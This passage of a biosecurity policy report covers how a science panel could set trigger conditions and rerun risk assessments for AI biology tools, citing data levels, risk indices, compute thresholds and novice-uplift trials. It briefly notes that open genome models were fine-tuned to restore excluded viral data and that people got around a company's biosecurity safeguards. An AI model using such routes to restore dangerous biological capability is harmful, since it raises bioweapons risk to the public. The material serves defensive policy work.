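Critics often complain that diplomacy takes years while AI models change in weeks, and the science mechanism's timeline supports this. The conference that ordered the mechanism was in session when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the mechanism can't exist before 2027 unless countries call a special conference.

The expert assessment from the Trieste discussions also went out of date quickly, before the body it was meant to test existed. In February 2024 the participants noted that protein design tools did not scale up to more complex systems such as viruses. In August 2026 the chair of the treaty negotiations opened a session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

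But much of the delay comes from infrequent meetings. The working group had 15 meeting days a year for four years, a total of about three months of ordinary office work. The rest of the four years went to waiting and informal talks between sessions. National governments can also be slow, as the long wait for the July 2026 research policy showed.

An international panel that reports once a year could track things that change slowly, such as which kinds of dataset laboratories are building, which countries screen DNA orders, and whether governments define "dangerous capability" the same way. It is far too slow to decide whether a particular chatbot needs a new safeguard, so national agencies and outside evaluators could test each model as it appears and pass their results to the panel.

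That arrangement would still work if meetings were slow, but not if a government could veto the findings. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) encouraged countries to voluntarily scan for dangerous technologies and share their thinking, so a government that preferred not to discuss its own research could say nothing. Independent experts could partly make up for that, but only if they can publish without needing every government's approval. By the end of the August session, delegates had postponed the question of consensus in the new bodies until December.

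## Choosing the conditions that start a review

Every panel first has to decide what to watch for. Its conditions should be narrow enough that it doesn't spend its time reviewing harmless models, but not so narrow that it risks missing a dangerous one until the news reports it.

In the National Academies committee's if-then chain, if dataset x exists, evaluators monitor for capability y, and if they find y, they watch for output z. For example, x might be a large set of measurements of how mutations change the severity of a viral disease. Capability y would be predicting the severity of a variant that nobody has studied, and z would be evidence that somebody was using such predictions to make a virus worse. Evaluators don't have to test every model for every danger, because each discovery narrows what they look for next.

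### The committee's four examples

The committee gave two examples about data and two about models:

1. If clear associations between viral sequences and virulence (how severe a disease a virus causes) become known, evaluate whether AI models can predict or design virulence.
2. If robust collections of viral genomes linked to epidemiological data, such as records of who fell ill and when, become available, assess whether anyone is developing models of transmissibility that could help design new threats.
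3. If models can infer from genetic sequences how pathogens cause disease and spread, watch for attempts to make existing pathogens more virulent or transmissible.
4. If models could predictably generate a new virus that can copy itself, assess the risk of weapons development.

All four developments would matter, but two competent experts could disagree about whether a given dataset or model met the condition, because several of the conditions' terms have no agreed measure.

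"Robust", for example, could refer to the number of genomes, the share of them with a linked health record, the error rate, or the number of separate outbreaks in the data. The committee's chapter describes how scientists combined viral genomes with epidemiological data to trace transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic. One reader could therefore argue that the second condition was met before the committee published it, while another could argue that no dataset is robust enough yet.

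"Predictably" needs a success rate. A model whose designs work once in 10,000 attempts and a model whose designs work half the time can both generate a virus, but only the second would save an attacker much laboratory work. "New" needs a minimum difference from known viruses, or a trivially altered copy would count. "Clear" could mean that the association predicts virulence to a stated accuracy for variants outside the original dataset. Even "available" is ambiguous, since a dataset on a company's private server may matter as much as a public one.

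The third example has a different problem. An agency that tests AI models would not see attempts to modify pathogens, because they happen in laboratories and people with bad intentions hide them. The condition therefore needs an intelligence service, a DNA supplier or a laboratory safety committee to detect them.

A new AI capability can also appear without a new dataset appearing first. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, mention EVEScape, a model built specifically to predict which viral mutations evade human immunity. It learned from data that predated the COVID-19 pandemic, so a panel that watched only for new datasets would have had no warning of it. The panel therefore has to watch for capabilities directly as well.

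### Evidence that data drives capability

Watching datasets makes sense only if a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues cite three results that suggest they do, at least for viruses.

Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a model that generates proteins, noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related tests. Evo 2 learned from genomes across the living world, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people, meaning roughly how well a variant functions and reproduces.

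In the third study, some of Bloomfield's co-authors restored the missing kind of data by fine-tuning Evo 2 (training the finished model a little further) on sequences from viruses that infect people. The model's perplexity then fell on similar sequences held back from training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next item in a sequence. Random guessing among DNA's four letters would score 4, and perfect prediction would score 1. The fine-tuned model was also better than the original at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

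These three results are decent evidence, since removing data made models worse and adding it made one better. The fine-tuning study is the most persuasive because it compares the same model before and after fine-tuning. But all three results come from computer benchmarks. A model that ranks variants correctly may still be unable to design a working virus, and none of the results shows how much data a dangerous ability would need.

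The fine-tuning study also shows that a developer may achieve little by excluding data from training once the model's weights are public. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier genome model whose academic developers had also left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Within a few weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the open model on a set of those viruses. Fine-tuning takes less computing power than training a model from scratch. If anyone can download both the model and the dangerous data, a panel should not treat the model as safe just because its training left that data out.

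Bloomfield and colleagues raise the most serious doubt about data-based conditions. They assume that the most worrying abilities require functional data, such as measurements of what each mutation does, because cells and organisms are too complicated for anyone to work out a virus's behaviour from its sequence alone. But several models already predict viral fitness using only sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues write that their classification of data would need revision if large models can generalise well enough from sequence data. A panel would then lose much of its early warning, because scientists have already published many viral sequences, whereas functional measurements are slow and expensive to produce.

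Researchers could settle much of this by training models with and without particular kinds of data and comparing the results, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. A panel would have good reason to fund that work early, because the results would show whether its cheapest warning sign is useful.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from them:

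- **BDL-0** is everything outside the other four levels, which means the vast majority of biological data.
- **BDL-1** is data that could teach a model the general patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- **BDL-2** concerns virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. From these data a model could learn, for example, which hosts a virus can infect, whether it might cross from animals to people, or how long it survives in the environment.
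- **BDL-3** concerns virus families likely to infect people. The data could teach a model about transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical treatment.
- **BDL-4** concerns virus families likely to cause human pandemics, and covers data on variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains.

The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated. The proposed access controls become stricter with each level.

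A panel could use the levels to start a review before a model exists. Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing the risks and benefits of a planned model if its developers intend to train it on any data from BDL-1 to BDL-4, or if they can reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability. They note that the data criterion takes less judgement, because developers know what data they plan to use but have to forecast the model's capabilities. That forecast is fairly easy for a model with one purpose, such as EVEScape, but much harder for a broad model such as Evo 2, so the data criterion helps most with broad models.

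BDL-1 may be too broad to justify a full review, though. It includes ordinary sequences of animal and plant viruses, and a large general collection used to train a protein model will probably contain some unless the developers remove them. Hanke and colleagues expect full reviews to apply to only a small fraction of biological models and say that most models so far pose no substantial risk. A panel could limit full reviews by asking for a short notification at BDL-1 and reserving them for the upper levels.

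The four levels above BDL-0 cover only viruses, so data about toxins or dangerous bacteria fall into BDL-0 by default. A panel that relied on the levels alone would get no warning from a new dataset on toxins.

### Sorting models by what they can do

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* starts from harmful results and works back to the AI abilities that could produce them. It takes its two categories of results from the US research policy of May 2024. Category 1 has nine, including making a pathogen more transmissible, making a toxin more poisonous, changing which hosts a pathogen infects, and helping it escape detection or treatment. Category 2 has four, all concerning pathogens that could cause a human pandemic: greater transmissibility, greater virulence, better immune evasion, and making or obtaining such a pathogen. Evaluators would test for all of them, starting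 with Category 2.

The last item in Category 2 also applies to chatbots, because it includes AI help with laboratory procedures. The other items mostly concern models that design or predict. According to the paper, which came out in May 2025, designing viral variants that evade immunity was the only listed AI ability that had been fully achieved and scientifically validated by then.

The paper argues for testing capabilities instead of checking models against a list of dangerous pathogens. Lists are easy to follow, but modern biotechnology often combines parts of different organisms, and people may stop looking for dangers not on the list. The argument is convincing for models, since the same design skill may work on many viruses. Lists are still useful in rules about data, because each dataset concerns particular organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues want the final version of their levels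 to name specific virus families, so that scientists can apply the definitions objectively.

A list of capabilities doesn't specify what level of each capability is too high. For example, a model might predict immune evasion only slightly better than chance, or well enough to replace months of experiments. The paper acknowledges that its categories are generic and calls for standard tests with thresholds that evaluators set in advance.

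RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, have gone further towards measuring the amount. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a set of slides for a January 2026 seminar, explains the method. The researchers defined eight categories of AI tool, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments, and found 1,131 tools in 76 countries. They narrowed these to 57 frontier tools and assessed each for capabilities relevant to misuse and for maturity and availability. They then combined the assessments into a single score.

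RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, indicating high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the Red tools could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Zakaria adds that more than 60 percent of the Red tools were open source, so a panel would be too late to restrict access to most of them.

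The capabilities list would flag any model that designs immune-evading variants, however crude or hard to obtain. RAND's score also depends on whether the model is mature and whether people can get it. A panel could use the list to decide what to test for and the score to decide which models to test first.

RAND's index is a snapshot, and most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will search the web for new tools, use a language model to sort them, and pass the worrying ones to experts. Governments would see more detail than the public. The observatory could do much of a panel's routine monitoring, but because it relies on published descriptions, it will miss private models and abilities that developers never mention.

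The agreement among these schemes is weaker support than it looks, because the same people wrote several of them. Jaspreet Pannu co-wrote the capabilities paper, the data levels and the review proposal by Hanke and colleagues. Hanke also worked on all three and belongs to the observatory's team. A panel should ask scientists outside this group, especially those who build the models, to try the categories on real cases.

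### How early each indicator warns

A panel could also watch computing power, laboratory automation or actual incidents. The indicators differ in how early they give a warning and how easily they mislead.

| Indicator | When the warning comes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | Before training, or before collection if funders report their plans | Older data may already be enough, and most users of the data are harmless |
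| Training compute | When a developer plans or finishes a training run | Small specialised models escape it, and large harmless ones trigger it |
| Model capability | After training, and ideally before release | Tests can miss abilities that appear when the model has other software to work with |
| Laboratory automation | While physical work is still an obstacle | Laboratories automate for many ordinary reasons |
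| Incident | After somebody has tried something | Cases are few, intentions are unclear, and quiet may mean that nobody noticed |

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is easy to estimate because, for many models, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of data items. A model with 10 billion parameters that trained on 2 trillion letters of DNA would have used about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

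That hypothetical model would have been just large enough to trigger a US rule. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations. As *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* recounts, developers later built genome models above that threshold, but the new administration revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold was a hundredth of the one in the EU's AI Act, so it suited biological models much better.

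Compute is a poor guide to biological danger. Zakaria points out that people can build many biological tools with modest computing power and open data. Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that a developer tried to leave out of a model, and it adds very little compute. The panel could use a compute threshold to identify large models, but it should never exempt a model from review for using little compute.

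**Laboratory automation** matters because it could make designs easier to produce physically and yield experimental data faster, which would improve the next model. Hanke and colleagues describe researchers connecting biological models to AI agents and automated laboratories, so that each round of results guides the next round of designs. Because automation spreads gradually, with no single event to trigger a review, a yearly review would suit it better than a threshold.

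**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what the panel cares about, but evaluators can easily test the wrong thing, often one model by itself when users combine several. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that agents add planning, memory and the use of outside software to a general-purpose model. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that such agents can already take the first steps in using biological tools, which could make the tools usable by people with less expertise. They did not show that an agent can complete a dangerous design, and they recommend targeted tests of that. But a better agent could make an old biological model more dangerous even though nobody has changed that model. The panel should therefore repeat some tests whenever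 a much better agent appears.

A capability condition may also have already been met when the panel adopts it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that general-purpose models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. AI developers made a weaker claim in 2025, saying only that they could not rule out such help. If Brent and McKelvey are right, existing models already meet a condition that begins "if a chatbot can help someone make a weapon". The panel should first test existing models against each new condition, and start a reassessment immediately if any of them meets it.

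**Incidents** give warning later than other triggers, but they can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. An attempted order for dangerous DNA is a more useful trigger than an attack because it comes before the harm. The evidence can still be ambiguous. For example, Anthropic said that the people it caught getting around its biosecurity safeguards in 2026 were working scientists. A serious incident should always start a reassessment, but a year without one is weak grounds for relaxing safeguards.

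### How much one alarm is worth

When dangerous models are rare, even a good indicator can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 5 percent of all models are dangerous (the base rate), and that a hypothetical test flags 90 percent of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). About 68 percent of the models it flags would be harmless.

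Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless models. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct:

P(dangerous, given an alarm) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A model that sets off the alarm is about six times as likely to be dangerous as a model picked at random, so the alarm deserves a prompt response. But a panel that restricted every flagged model would restrict 95 harmless ones to catch 45 dangerous ones. Researchers would soon stop trusting the panel, and developers would have a good argument for ignoring it.

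A 32 percent chance of catastrophe is far above any sensible break-even point, so the panel should restrict the model if it must choose at once between that and doing nothing. Usually, though, it can spend a few weeks finding out more, which does much less harm than 95 needless restrictions. Reviewing first is therefore usually consistent with the case for acting without proof. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the alarm should also trigger a short hold on publication.

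If the 140 flagged models take a second test that is just as accurate and independent of the first, it will flag, on average, 40.5 of the 45 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. A model flagged by both tests therefore has an 81 percent chance (40.5/50) of being dangerous, which makes two alarms a much better basis for a restriction than a single alarm.

Requiring two alarms increases the number of dangerous models missed from 5 of the 50, with the first test alone, to 9.5. A panel should therefore let a single alarm start a reassessment and use the second indicator when deciding whether to restrict.

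The improvement also depends on the tests being independent, meaning that a harmless model that set off the first test is no more likely than other harmless models to set off the second. Two quizzes that draw on the same textbooks would not be independent. If half of the false alarms recurred on the second test, 47.5 harmless models would remain, and the chance of danger after two alarms would be only about 46 percent. False alarms can also recur when a panel combines a data indicator with a capability test. A vaccine developer's model may have learned from data on immune evasion and score well on predicting it, both because it was built for vaccine work. A laboratory check on a safe stand-in organism would be more independent of a computer test, but it would take longer.

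Nobody knows the true base rate, but RAND's index shows how much it matters. RAND rated 13 tools Red, which is 23 percent of the 57 it scored and about 1 percent of all 1,131. The 1 percent is a minimum because RAND did not score the rest. If we simplify by treating Red as dangerous, an alarm from the hypothetical test would be right 73 percent of the time among the 57 and about 9 percent of the time among all 1,131. It is therefore worth using a quick screen, such as the data level or the model's stated purpose, to choose which models to test.

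The sensitivity and specificity of real tests are also unknown, since nobody has a collection of models known to be dangerous. The panel can at least record how many alarms the reassessments confirm. The threshold is probably too low if the reassessments reject nearly all the alarms, but if they confirm every one, it may be too high, and dangerous models may be scoring below it.

### Turning a vague condition into a usable one

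The committee's second example, on viral genomes linked to epidemiological data, can serve to show what a usable condition needs. A panel might replace it with the following, in which all the numbers are invented:

- **Measure:** the number of viral genomes in a dataset that researchers have linked to an estimate of how easily that strain spread between people.
- **Threshold:** 5,000 linked genomes from at least 10 separate outbreaks.
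- **Owner:** the organisation funding the research reports any project that it expects to reach the threshold. A named official at the national testing agency keeps the register and alerts the panel.
- **Deadline:** the funder reports within 14 days of approving the project. The panel begins a reassessment within 30 days of the report and publishes its conclusion within 90.
- **Expiry date:** the condition lapses after two years unless the panel votes to renew it and gives its reasons.

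The reassessment would then ask the committee's original question, whether models could use such data to help design a more transmissible virus.

The threshold of 5,000 could easily be wrong, since no method exists to work out how much data a capability needs. But, as with the Pathogen Data Board's rules, an exact number is easier to correct than a vague word such as "robust". The panel would also have to count related datasets together, or a project could stay under the threshold by publishing its results in parts.

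Reporting at the funding stage gives the panel months or even years of notice before the data exist. It would miss privately funded work unless a law covered it, so the people who run large public databases should report too. An outbreak of a new virus might push a dataset over the threshold within weeks, just when scientists most need to share it. Meeting the condition only starts a review, so scientists could keep sharing the data while the panel works.

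The expiry date makes the panel recheck a threshold that newer research may have made outdated. The date should apply only to the condition. A restriction already in force should stay until the panel decides on it separately. Otherwise, a missed vote could lift it by accident.

Before adopting the condition, the panel should try it on existing datasets. Data on the COVID-19 virus would probably exceed the threshold, so the panel should review them once at the start and then apply the condition to new collections. If the trial also flags dozens of datasets that no expert worries about, the panel can raise the threshold before anyone has to report.

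## Rerunning the risk assessment

When a model or dataset crosses a threshold, the panel knows only that something has changed. It then has a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to find out whether anyone has become more able to cause harm. The work has seven steps:

1. **Define the question.** Name the AI system, the people who might misuse it, the harm they might do, and the period the finding will cover.
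2. **Fix the comparison without AI.** Specify what the same people could do with the tools they would otherwise have.
3. **Gather evidence.** Collect existing results and commission any missing test that can finish in time.
4. **Apply a threat model.** This is an account of the steps between somebody's intention and actual harm. The panel works out which steps the AI system makes easier and which stay as hard as before.
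5. **State confidence.** Give a probability or a range, and explain what it rests on.
6. **Record dissent.** Publish the minority's reasons, including what evidence would change its mind.
7. **Give a dated finding.** List the model versions it covers and the date when it lapses.

The panel should finish the first two steps before it sees any new results. Otherwise members can pick the comparison that makes AI look most or least dangerous, depending on whether they want a restriction.

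### Fixing the question in advance

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set out criteria for a study of this kind and then ran one, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of them work at Amazon or did at the time. For biology, they defined a non-expert as someone who had passed at least one college course in a relevant life science but had no degree in one. The imagined attack had to aim at 100 or more casualties. The baseline without the AI model was the internet and an ordinary search engine.

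Some participants wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Others never used the model, and the rest used it from the start. This design let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The same model could therefore cross a threshold for the quality of its instructions while staying below one for uplift. A panel that had not chosen between these thresholds beforehand could report whichever result it preferred. The study is limited because a good plan on paper may fail in a laboratory.

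The choice of comparison can change the answer just as much. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam, Reflection's model, or Kimi K3, a rival. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that one participant was a large outlier, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. A comparison between two AI models can't establish that, because both might help a great deal. At best, it can show whether releasing Beam would add to the risk that exists with Kimi K3 already available. A developer can reasonably ask that question, but a panel needs a fixed-year baseline like those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

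### The four factors

The National Academies' 2018 report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* provides a four-factor framework for the threat model. The 2025 committee wanted any if-then strategy to use all four factors.

| Factor | What the panel considers | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How easily and reliably people can use it | Better designs and advice mean fewer failed attempts |
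| Usability as a weapon | Production and delivery, likely casualties, and how predictable the result is | Biological models might predict better how an altered pathogen would behave |
| Requirements of actors | The expertise and resources an attacker needs | A chatbot could replace some expertise, and robots might later replace some manual skill |
| Potential for mitigation | How well society could prevent, detect and respond to an attack | AI could speed up vaccines, but an unfamiliar design could delay the response |

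The usual tests of AI models mainly concern the first and third factors. The second depends heavily on engineering, and the National Academies wrote in 2025 that the basic problems of producing and delivering a biological weapon had not changed in recent years. A change in the fourth, such as a better vaccine, can lower the risk even while a model improves.

The overall chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose an untrained attacker has a 20 percent chance of making a sound plan, a 10 percent chance of getting the materials, a 5 percent chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50 percent chance of carrying out a release. (These figures are invented, and each assumes success at the previous step.) The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.05 percent. If a chatbot raises the first figure to 80 percent and changes nothing else,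 the overall chance quadruples to 0.2 percent, though the attacker will still almost certainly fail.

The panel should report both the fourfold increase and the low total. The increase matters if many people might try, or if AI leads more people to try. Anyone deciding how much burden to place on legitimate researchers also needs to consider how low the total is.

The reassessment should also make separate estimates for different attackers, because a single figure for "uplift" would hide the differences between them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, argue that lone actors mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and still lack laboratory skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. States may gain less in relative terms because they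 start with more, but a small improvement in their capabilities could matter more. A laboratory insider may already have access that chatbot restrictions would not affect.

### The 2025 report as a graded finding

The National Academies committee's report is a useful model because it graded three possible harms separately:

- **Toxins: capable.** Biological AI models could already design and redesign toxins. The threat would probably stay local, because a toxin does not spread from person to person.
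- **Modified pathogens: partly capable.** Models might predict some specific features related to virulence, but poor data and the complexity of infection limited them.
- **Wholly new viruses: not capable.** No available model could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset suitable for training one. It also judged that this ability, if it came, would be the most serious of the three.

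The grades reflect the complexity of what is being designed. A toxin is a single molecule, whereas a virus has to copy itself, survive and spread, each of which depends on many interactions with its host. The committee noted that a public database held more than 15 million genetic sequences of the COVID-19 virus, but scientists had measured properties such as immune evasion for only a small fraction of them. Even with adeno-associated viruses, which are used in gene therapy and have unusually good data, designers had to make and test many candidates to change which cells the virus enters.

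Each grade came with reasons that a later reader can check, which is the report's main strength as a model. But the committee gave no probabilities or expiry date for the grades. It also said it had not made a formal risk assessment, which would have to consider intent, and it left general chatbots out of scope.

Later work has made the committee's wording of the third grade out of date. In September 2025, six months after the report, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute shared a study in which AI models designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 designs they made and tested, 16 worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. The successful viruses were close relatives of natural ones, so it is debatable whether the models designed them "from scratch". But existing genomes clearly provided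 good enough data for designing this kind of virus.

The committee's narrower conclusion, that AI could not design and help build a new agent that could cause an epidemic, has held up better. Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. A panel updating the third grade could split it into "demonstrated" for small viruses that infect bacteria and "not demonstrated" for human viruses.

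The second grade, "modified pathogens", also needs splitting, because a single grade is too coarse if AI can modify one trait but not another. The committee assessed virulence. Two months after it reported, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* counted the design of immune-evading variants as already achieved, which doesn't contradict the committee because immune evasion is a different trait.

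The committee's point that designs still need laborious building and testing mostly holds, though it is somewhat weaker now. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then correctly assembled DNA in three experiments. Chan and colleagues also describe a robotic system that grew cells about as well as people did by hand. These are routine laboratory tasks, far from making a weapon, but the committee had named better automated laboratories as a development to watch.

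### What quizzes and written plans can show

**Knowledge tests** are quick, and evaluators can repeat them on every new model, but, as Karnofsky warned, they can't show how close a strong model is to a threshold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8 percent, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. A high score shows that the model contains useful knowledge, but not that a beginner can extract it, recognise the model's mistakes and act on the correct information.

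In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people using AI models, rather than the models alone. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer computing tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. None had much experience of complex biological experiments. People with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison.

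This is strong evidence of uplift on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using much of what the models could do. That limit on uplift may shrink as people learn to use the models better, and it would not apply to an AI agent that does the task itself. The safeguards of the time were not much of an obstacle, as 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

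**Expert red-teaming** has specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, or judge attack plans that other people wrote with it. A red team can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't easily show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Early studies give mixed guidance even on written plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compared four of them. A classroom exercise reported that chatbots could spread dangerous knowledge, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, each included one, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without enough detail for outsiders to judge it. The four studies are not fully independent, because the same contractor took part in three of them.

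### The trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

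The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They got goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

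Five harmless tasks represented parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of them: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

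The AI group tended to do better on the smaller steps. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5 percent. (The main result has the same upper limit, but it is a separate estimate.) They chose this analysis after seeing the trial's results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, which they had registered in advance.

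### Why the trial proves neither safety nor danger

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports no significant advantage from AI but a positive trend. Both descriptions are accurate, and a panel member could quote either one alone to support a decision they had already made.

The trial can't prove safety, mainly because it was too small for such a hard task. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they actually found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose a panel had started with a 30 percent belief that AI doubled the odds, and otherwise expected no effect. If the test gives a false positive 5 percent of the time, the probability after a non-significant result is:

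P(doubling, given no significant result) = (0.3 × 0.64) / (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

So the belief should fall from 30 percent to about 22 percent. A trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting the doubling would have lowered it to about 4 percent. This calculation is simplified, because the actual counts contain a little more information than "not significant", but it shows that a null result from a weak test should provide little reassurance.

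The trial doesn't prove danger either. The interval around the 1.4 estimate includes the possibility of no benefit, or even of worse performance. The panel also can't cube 1.4 to get an almost threefold uplift for completing all three main tasks, because the same people tend to do well on several tasks. The researchers' estimate for completing all three was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

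With 4 successes out of 77, the true completion rate for people like these was probably between about 1 and 13 percent. If the panel had set its threshold at half of all beginners, as in the example at the start of this report, these models were plainly below it. But a threshold of 10 percent falls within that range, so the trial couldn't show whether the models had reached it. A panel should do this calculation before paying for a trial, so that it recruits enough people to tell whether the completion rate reaches its threshold.

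A panel could fairly conclude from the trial that, as of August 2025, leading chatbots probably gave beginners modest help with individual laboratory tasks, and that an effect above about 2.6 times on a typical task was unlikely. This conclusion would not cover later models, trained attackers, or the work of getting materials or setting up a laboratory, because the trial tested none of these.

### What has changed since August 2025

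*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the trial's transcripts, reports that the models often gave participants wrong advice. Many people had blamed the poor results on a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing. If wrong advice was also a large part of the problem, the trial's result may not last, because a better model could give correct advice. The paper reports that the accuracy of the advice had risen by 2026.

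That is good evidence that the 2025 result is becoming outdated, but it doesn't tell us the new success rate. Participants also had problems that more accurate text might not fix. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

A repeat with newer models would settle much of this. Reflection said in November 2026 that it was in the early stages of laboratory trials. In a post for METR (2026), a senior author on the 2025 trial proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside quick tests of each new model. Four leading models came out while the first trial was under way, so a trial for every release is unrealistic. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but much of that money and time went into working out how to run it, and adding another model to a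 trial costs relatively little.

### Asking experts for probabilities

No trial can measure the chance of an actual attack, so the panel will have to use judgement for the rest of the threat model. Structured expert judgement makes this easier to check. Each expert privately gives a probability, sees the others' answers and reasons, and then gives a second probability. The panel publishes the spread as well as the median.

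The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar around the laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the three tasks.

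| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard their subject is for a beginner. The groups were too small for the differences between them to be statistically significant, so the differences don't justify dropping virologists from a panel, but they are a reason to include some people with good forecasting records and to track how accurate the panel's forecasts are.

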